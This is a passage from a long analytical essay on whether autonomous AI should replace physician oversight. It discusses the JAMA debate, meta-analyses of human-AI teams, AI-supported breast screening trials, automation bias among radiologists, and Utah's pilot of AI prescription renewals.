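In 2024, physicians with GPT-4 fell well short of GPT-4 by itself. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote an essay in JAMA with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla that treats this kind of result as the normal one. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* takes issue with Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The four authors expect the reverse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

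1. Language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The gap will probably widen.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than AI with people correcting it.
3. So for these tasks, AI without a physician is likely to provide the best care.

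They expect such systems to be ready for some clinical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

They offer two mechanisms for the second premise, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One is algorithm aversion, which they say researchers have found in about 75% of studies, most strongly among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, for which they cite the colonoscopy research. The reviewer formula from the heart-sound experiment also supports their case when the AI is very accurate. They also point to chess, where teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers alone but had lost that advantage by 2017.

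The evidence for the first premise is extensive, but the comparisons are often uneven. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at lower cost, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as few would choose to do in practice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) tabulates comparisons of this kind and warns that most of them use simulated cases and don't establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care.

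One of the essay's examples did involve real treatment. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Insulin adjustment is a narrow task with a measurable target and frequent feedback, so it is among the easiest clinical tasks for software to do well.

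### Two reviews of people working with AI

The second premise rests mainly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

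On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better performer of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.23$). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people ($g = -0.54$, 95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.37).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers think this is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the software.

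If this holds for physicians, the usual picture of oversight is backwards, because people are worst at correcting a system when it outperforms them. But the finding may not transfer directly. Many of the participants were students or online workers judging things they had no expertise in. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so almost all predate today's language models. The results also varied enormously between experiments.

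In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the meta-analysis provides evidence mostly about that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the AI in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than either alone ($g = 0.22$), but the estimate is far too uncertain to rely on.

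The other review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. Rajiva Gupta, a physician, reports in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that the review found clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Medical Economics quotes the review's conclusion that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of the clinician and the AI.

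This finding is too weak to support the JAMA essay's argument. Teams that didn't outperform AI alone may have done about as well, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If so, removing the physician would save money without making care more accurate. A newer meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that teams "did not universally outperform" AI alone, and described the evidence as highly uncertain.

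How the person and the AI work together may matter as much as whether they do. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the decision to the other. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses all 74 papers behind the Vaccaro meta-analysis and attributes its pessimistic result to experiments that paid too little attention to whether people could learn. That may be right, but feedback alone may not be enough, since the physicians who saw every outcome of an invented drug still trusted meaningless AI labels.

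There is also direct evidence against the second premise as a general rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AIs diagnosed most accurately, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. A person who is less accurate overall can still improve a group's answer if she tends to be right where the software is wrong. This study also used written cases, and few clinics could gather several physicians for each patient. But it does show that the loss of accuracy comes from how people and AI are combined, and that including a weaker member doesn't inevitably cause it.

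### Caveats and interests

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge many of these limits. According to Medical Economics, they concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that some studies since 2024 found physicians equal to AI or better (for instance, on cases with atypical features), and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. They also accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical care will need people for now. If physicians do better on atypical cases, the best arrangement might be to send those cases to them and leave the rest to the AI. That would require a reliable way to tell which cases are atypical.

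Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Such companies stand to gain if health systems buy AI that works without physicians. This is a good reason to check the essay's evidence closely, especially since some of the comparisons it cites involve systems from Google and Microsoft. But it doesn't justify dismissing the meta-analysis, whose authors work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

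Sumant Ranji, a physician, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that the essay mistakes better processes for better care. He argues that hospitals made the same mistake for decades when they tried to improve quality by adopting measures that were easy to record but did little for patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which records improved but treatment failure did not detectably fall.

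Ranji is right that a score on a diagnostic task isn't an outcome, but the Kenyan trial can't settle his dispute with Emanuel because it compared clinicians with and without AI, and nobody received care from AI alone. Emanuel could say that he would predict the disappointing outcome when clinicians disregard sound advice. Ranji could answer that nobody knows whether the patients would have done better if the clinicians had followed it. To find out, researchers would need a third group in which the AI's advice took effect without a clinician's approval. Such a trial would be hard to run now. As epocrates, a medical reference service, points out, regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human, and insurers have no category for care without one.

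### Who is more accurate, and who should decide

Even a perfect trial would show only which of AI alone, physicians alone or both together is most accurate and produces the best outcomes. Accuracy doesn't settle who should make the decision for a particular patient, which is a normative question.

Suppose the best available estimate, given by an AI, is that a thyroid nodule has a 3% chance of being malignant. By the inequality from the earlier example, a biopsy is worth having when $pM > (1-p)H$, where $p$ is the probability of cancer, $M$ is the harm of a missed cancer and $H$ is the harm of a needless biopsy. A patient who considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy should go without one, since 0.6 is less than 0.97. A patient who considers it 50 times as bad should have one, since 1.5 is more than 0.97. Both patients can fully accept the AI's estimate and still have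 reason to choose differently. A more accurate model would improve the estimate of $p$, but it couldn't establish how much either patient ought to fear a missed cancer.

The American Medical Association (AMA) mostly addresses the normative question in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which came out in the same week as the JAMA essay. The AMA accepts that individual tasks will change but lists five responsibilities that it says will not, including human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology. On clinical judgement, it says physicians remain responsible for balancing competing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

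This describes what physicians should be responsible for but gives no evidence that patients do better when physicians review an AI's diagnosis. The framework makes one empirical assumption, that physicians will "intervene when technology fails to serve the needs of individual patients", but the participants in the heart-sound experiment were poor at noticing such a failure. Like the Khoslas, the AMA has an interest in the answer, because it represents physicians.

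Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the essay more directly. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) quotes him asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Perhaps few people would today, but patients' preferences could change if they learned that the model was safer. Whyte also doubts, more persuasively, that performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine at all. If he is right, then even if a system did better in every comparison in the JAMA essay, that would not show that it can do a physician's whole job.

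Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, who also worked on the trial by Everett and colleagues, offer a more developed reply in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They grant that AI can match or exceed physicians at diagnosing written cases. As UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports, they think choosing what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Real patients often differ from those in clinical trials, so departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

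For Parsons and Rodman, the clinician's lasting role is therefore to take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty. They add that she must think the decision through herself and have a personal stake in how it turns out. A physician who signs 200 AI recommendations in an afternoon would not meet this condition. Their argument does not support nominal review, and a hospital that relied on their argument would have to give physicians time to think.

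The claim that having a stake improves decisions is less certain. Parsons and Rodman suggest that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". No doubt she does, but not always to the patient's benefit. In the thyroid example, the endocrinologist had a stake in the outcome, her own liability $L$, and it helped tip her towards a needless biopsy. It is also an empirical question how often patients benefit when physicians depart from standard advice, and the Kenyan panel's low opinion of how officers responded to red alerts is not encouraging.

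The normative argument doesn't by itself show that a physician is needed, either. The patient bears the risk, so the decision should reflect the patient's values, which a physician can misjudge as easily as a scan. The best argument for involving her is that she can help the patient work out what he wants and can act on a reason the software was never given, such as a fear of bleeding. That argument will weaken if language models become good at such conversations, and accountability will then be the main reason left to keep her. Even then, meaningful human control doesn't require the accountable person to approve every case.

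Insulin treatment shows how the two questions can have different answers. Gupta describes UpDoc, a system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 to give dosing instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the blood sugar target and the limits. Within those limits, the system tells the patient how much insulin to take, or withholds advice and directs the patient to seek help. Software may well be better at the daily adjustments. But a patient who lives alone and fears collapsing at night from low blood sugar might reasonably prefer a higher target than the guideline recommends, and whether he gets it depends on his conversation with the clinician who sets it.

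## Dividing the reading between AI and radiologists: breast screening

In the insulin example, clinicians set the limits and software makes the daily adjustments within them. Breast screening programmes are starting to divide the work differently. Software estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, and the programme uses the estimate to decide how many radiologists look at her images.

### Double reading and the MASAI trial

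European guidelines recommend double reading for screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast), according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Two radiologists each examine the images independently and decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. If they disagree, a third expert or a panel makes the final decision (arbitration), so a cancer that one radiologist misses can still be detected.

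Reading screening mammograms takes a lot of radiologists' time. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and no sign of cancer in most of them. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030.

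A Swedish randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

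Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines their figures with counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* and detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the number of cancers screening detected as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined.

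| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The detection rate was 1.29 times as high with AI support (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Recalls hardly changed. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

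The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 0.88 times as high in the AI group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. The interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial can't establish a reduction, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases".

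Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would have come to light within two years anyway, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies a fall of only about 33. Chance may explain some of the difference. To the extent that it doesn't, the software helped radiologists find cancers that would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or that would never have troubled the women. Finding the last kind is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does only harm.

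*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra cancers as a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but a cancer that grows too slowly to matter could look the same. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would be better evidence that the software had led to earlier diagnoses. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the question, because detecting an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity too.

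### Human readings for 1,000 examinations

Leaving arbitration aside, double reading of 1,000 examinations takes 2,000 human readings. MASAI reduced the reading workload by 44.2%, so the same examinations would take

$$2{,}000 \times (1 - 0.442) = 1{,}116.$$

At least one radiologist read every examination, which accounts for 1,000 of these readings. The other 116 are second readings, so about 116 examinations went to two radiologists and 884 went to one. If the trial's workload figure includes arbitration, fewer examinations went to two radiologists. For example, if arbitration added 80 readings per 1,000 examinations in both groups, the number would be about 81.

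By this count, sorting only partly lets radiologists concentrate on difficult cases. The 116 high-scoring examinations get 232 readings, the same number as under double reading. Their share of all readings rises from 12% to 21% only because the other examinations get fewer. Nearly four in five readings are still of images that the software scores as less suspicious. The sorting rule saves radiologists' time, and whether harder cases benefit depends on how the hospital uses that time.

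*Performance across different versions*, a Norwegian study, reports that the version of the software used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. If the same share applied to the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in MASAI, about 5.6 would be among the 116 examinations per 1,000 that had two readers, or one in 21. About 0.8 would be among the 884 with one reader, or roughly one in 1,070. Under double reading, radiologists found cancer in one examination in 200. These figures are rough because they combine two countries' programmes, but a radiologist reading low-scoring images would evidently go a long time between cancers.

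Dr. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that sorting examinations with AI matters because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. He also asks whether readers of the more suspicious images would overestimate how many contain cancer, since removing even half of all examinations as normal would only raise the prevalence from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

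More than half of the interval cancers in the Norwegian study had scores below 10, so under MASAI's rule those women would have had only one reader. A second reader might not have detected these cancers, because double reading is standard in such programmes and had already failed to find them. But the software is a poor guide to which cancers people will miss. A newer version was no better at this, although it gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader without any radiologist or patient making that choice.

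### Four places for AI in the pathway

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI in screening: sorting examinations, replacing one of the two readers, and advising a radiologist before she decides. Software can also clear images without a radiologist seeing them. The table shows what people still do in each arrangement.

| What the AI does | What people still judge | What happens on disagreement |
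|---|---|---|
| Sorts examinations before reading | One or two readers decide whether each image looks suspicious | People arbitrate |
| Replaces the second reader | One reader judges every image | People arbitrate between the reader and the AI |
| Marks suspicious areas | The reader decides what a mark means and searches the rest of the image | The reader decides, unless a second reader disagrees with her |
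| Clears low-risk images by itself | Readers judge the remaining images, and the programme chooses the cut-off | Nobody reads a cleared image, so nobody can disagree |

MASAI combined sorting with marking, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI as a replacement reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

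Under "AI alone", the software still couldn't recall a woman by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how ScreenTrustCAD sent every examination above a set risk score to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results during their own readings, so the results couldn't influence them. The AI prompted people to look again at examinations that both radiologists might have misread.

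Marking probably matters most where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in South Korea's national programme. In AI-STREAM, which followed women in that programme, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls didn't change significantly. The AI gave radiologists something like a second opinion without replacing a colleague.

When AI clears images without a radiologist, there is no human in the loop for those women. Ridley (2026), in *Week in Review*, reports that Spanish researchers had success in March with a strategy in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations. At that rate, about 667 in every 1,000 women would get a result that no radiologist had checked. The important human decision is then the choice of cut-off, which determines how many missed cancers the programme will accept in return for less reading.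 Radiologists have no chance to correct that choice in individual cases.

An AI score can also lead to more care by prompting further checks on women whom radiologists have cleared. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, invited women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Each woman could choose whether to join, and those who did had an even chance of an extra MRI scan.

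### When the marks are wrong

The arrangements that keep a radiologist in the loop assume she can disagree with the software. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested this by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

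With correct AI suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced readers and 46% among even the most experienced. This comparison may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists always had advice and some would have given the wrong rating without it. Neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can also differ less in practice than a right and a wrong diagnosis.

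A newer British study did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms without AI, then judged them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

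False marks did less damage. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, specificity (the share that readers correctly passed) rose from 21% without the AI's marks to 39% with them. Readers flagged fewer cases in the second session whether the AI had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which could also explain some of the missed cancers. Because the unaided session always came first, the study can't separate that change from the effect of the marks.

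The eye-tracking results suggest that readers' judgement changed as well as their attention. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' rate of fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 a second and the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These differences are small next to the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers probably looked at many of the missed cancers and took the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing was wrong.

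The same behaviour can help when the software is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the cancer is in the marked area, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

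This is how automation bias and MASAI's good results can both be real. Suppose the AI fails to mark a share $u$ of cancers, and that readers' sensitivity for those falls by 32 points. To break even, their sensitivity for marked cancers must rise by

$$\frac{32u}{1-u} \text{ points.}$$

If the AI leaves one cancer in five unmarked, the rise has to be 8 points. The experiments deliberately include many AI errors, whereas a trial measures the net effect when errors occur at their usual rate in screening. But a programme that does better overall can still miss a cancer that a woman's radiologist would have found without AI.

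Training may reduce the problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which misleading estimates nearly halved early residents' accuracy on cancers. Accuracy held steady among advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. It did not hold steady among the far more experienced NHS readers, so seniority is an unreliable safeguard.

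### Advice before or after the first reading

Radiologists who read the image before seeing the AI's verdict search it without knowing where the software looked. The heart-sound experiment gave little support to the idea that this protects their judgment, because physicians abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed. The evidence in mammography is less direct. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied residents who saw the AI's output only after giving their own rating. When they changed the rating, the reasons were split fairly evenly among noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear causes. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

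So late advice sometimes made residents look again and sometimes just persuaded them. If the AI made a resident surer of a wrong rating, that would be false confirmation. The study had no group that saw the AI's advice first, so it can't show that giving the advice later was better.

A British trial called EDITH will provide a larger comparison. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, and each clinic day will be randomly assigned one of three reading methods. The first is double reading. In the second, the AI checks images after a human reader. In the third, the AI sorts the images first, and readers can see its decision. People arbitrate disagreements about recall, and when the AI sorts first, a very high AI score always leads to arbitration, so a single reader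 can't dismiss it.

EDITH won't isolate the effect of when readers get the AI's advice, because its two AI groups also differ in the number of readers. It will record reader behaviour, time on task, interval cancers and cancers at the next screening round. The next-round count should help to distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. NHS England announced in November 2026, in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, that recruitment had begun in Cambridge. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening.

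### More power over each image, and less reason to look hard

Sorting gives the single reader more power over a low-scoring examination than she had under double reading, because no second radiologist will look for a cancer she misses. Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that feeling accountable for a decision can reduce automation bias, so working alone might make her more careful. But the software has already rated the image as less suspicious, and she may read about a thousand such images for every cancer. Under enough time pressure, her reading could become nominal review.

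The rough count above suggests that it doesn't have to. About one in eight of the cancers found at screening in Norway were in low-scoring images, so a programme that cleared all such images automatically would have missed them. If single readers find most of these cancers, the readers' judgement changes outcomes. Programmes could check this by reporting how many cancers single readers find in low-scoring images and how long they spend on each image.

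Under sorting, the main loss for radiologists is that most images no longer get an independent reading by a colleague, which could expose a mistake. Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads EDITH, says in the NHS announcement that "all clinical decisions" will remain with NHS staff. That is accurate for the decision to recall, but the score determines whether a woman gets one reader or two, which also affects her care.

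Sorting could also affect radiologists' skill. A radiologist who used to read 8,000 screening mammograms a year would read about 4,460 if her workload fell by 44.2%, below the 5,000 that European guidelines require. A programme short of radiologists could avoid this by giving each one a larger share of the examinations, but doing so would free less of their time for patients who need tests and treatment.

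### What women are told

Lund University says that women in Sweden's screening programme notice no difference, because the AI is used only after they have had their mammogram. A woman would have no way of knowing how many people had read hers unless someone told her.

Women in EDITH get a link to an explanation with their invitation. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says they can refuse AI by contacting the centre beforehand or telling staff at the appointment. Two experts will then read their images without it. If a woman refuses later, the AI may already have helped to read her images, which "cannot be undone", but the researchers can still leave her data out of the results. Women who take part aren't told which group they are in.

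Some patients have registered with the National Data Opt-Out, which stops the NHS from sharing their records for research and planning. EDITH won't collect these patients' data for its results, but they may not realise that AI could still help to read their mammograms unless they separately ask the screening centre not to use it.

The information sheet says that in the sorting group, one expert will check the images if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low. It then says that at least two human experts will make "final decisions about cancer detection". These statements are hard to reconcile. The second is true of images that two people read or that go to arbitration, but if a single reader and the AI both find nothing suspicious, the procedure in the registry gives no reason for a second person to look. A woman could therefore read the sheet and still not know whether one person or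 two would clear a normal mammogram, which might matter to her in deciding whether to opt out.

A woman who opts out of EDITH loses little, because she still gets the double reading that was already standard. That choice would be harder to keep offering if a programme adopted AI and then reduced the number of radiologists available for second readings.

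## Prescription renewal without a clinician: the Utah pilot

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. A pilot in Utah could eventually involve less human review than that. The state has an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up that runs an online health assistant, that lets the company's AI renew prescriptions. At first, a physician approves each renewal. If the results are good enough, no clinician will look at most renewals.

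The results published so far from the Utah pilot come from its first phase, when a physician had to approve every renewal, although *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) described the AI as renewing prescriptions without physician involvement. The state is using the results from this supervised phase to decide whether to stop requiring a physician's approval.

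### How a renewal works

The patient first confirms that he is in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the remaining steps. The patient creates a free account, proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs the label of his current medicine. The software then checks Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If the software finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

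The software then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects or new medical problems. It also asks about other medicines, allergies and any laboratory tests he should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to his pharmacy. If they don't, or if they conflict with each other, it refers the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. Becker's reports that the company charges $4 per renewal.

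The software can't start a drug or change a dose, and it can renew only the about 190 drugs on an agreed list. Becker's reports that the list excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. The first category is too broad, because the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers, but no opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin (for diabetes) and several statins, because the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

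### What 250 reviewed renewals can establish

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now requires 250 first-phase renewals for each group of drugs, and the office must approve the move to the second phase.

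Suppose the physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{250}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{250} = 1.2\%.$$

A first phase with no serious errors is therefore compatible with a serious error rate of one in 83 renewals, or about 1.2%. If the second phase also had none, bringing the total to 1,250 renewals, the upper bound would fall to 0.24%.

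The bound also applies only to the mix of drugs that patients request. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and the cardiovascular class has about 40. If the state's groups match these classes, 250 renewals in that class would average about six per drug, and six renewals of one drug without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. Most of the sample could be renewals of a common blood pressure tablet, while a rarely requested drug with more serious risks could move to the next phase almost untested. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, was on the original list.

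Physicians can count only the errors they notice. The reviewers in the heart-sound experiment caught about 58% of the AI's errors in the last block. If the physicians in Utah did equally well, their 250 reviews would provide as much evidence as about 145 reviews that caught every error, and the upper bound would be 2.1%. Even a perfect reviewer working from the information the software collected would miss any symptom the patient didn't mention.

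### From 99.2% to 91%

Doctronic's application cited a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, in which its AI's treatment plans aligned with those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. These were urgent-care consultations, where a patient brings a new problem, whereas a renewal requires judging whether an old treatment still suits someone whose health may have changed. The 99.2% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. In at least 18% of cases, then, the plans aligned although the diagnoses differed. Those conditions may have similar treatments, or the standard for alignment may have been loose.

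TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the pilot's first five months, which are more relevant. The table converts them to figures per 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as laboratory results) |
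| Escalated to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI was too cautious) |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The other 65 matter most for the later phases, when the AI would have sent them to a pharmacy by itself. A physician wanting another test doesn't mean the renewal would have done harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

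The state demands much closer agreement from Legion Health, which also has a renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion's AI must agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. At 91%, there would be about 22. Doctronic's agreement lists how often its AI matches physicians as a benchmark but gives no number. The two companies may count disagreements differently, but the gap is large enough to deserve attention.

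In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable defence of the 91%. If so, a second physician would fail Legion's test too, and part of the 9% reflects how cautious a particular reviewer is. Yesil (2026) reports in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, a short blog post, that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, but doesn't explain how that review worked. If the second reviewers looked only at disputed cases, agreement could only go up, because nobody would have rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved.

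Physicians may also agree with the AI too often because, as in the earlier experiments, they already know its recommendation when they review a renewal. The agreement with Doctronic requires them to have a Utah licence but not to be independent of the company. A stricter test would have outside physicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

### The dispute

State and federal rules normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). A 2024 Utah law lets the state's AI office and the relevant regulator temporarily suspend enforcement of particular state rules for one company. They can't suspend federal rules, so the pilot also depends on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not intervening. In January, the FDA declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. By July,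 it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The state's case is mostly about access and cost. In its memo, the AI office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suppose. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone.

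The office admits that the comparison is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. The missing medical record matters most for patients with long-term conditions, like Doctronic's, because the decision to renew depends on whether their kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic can't.

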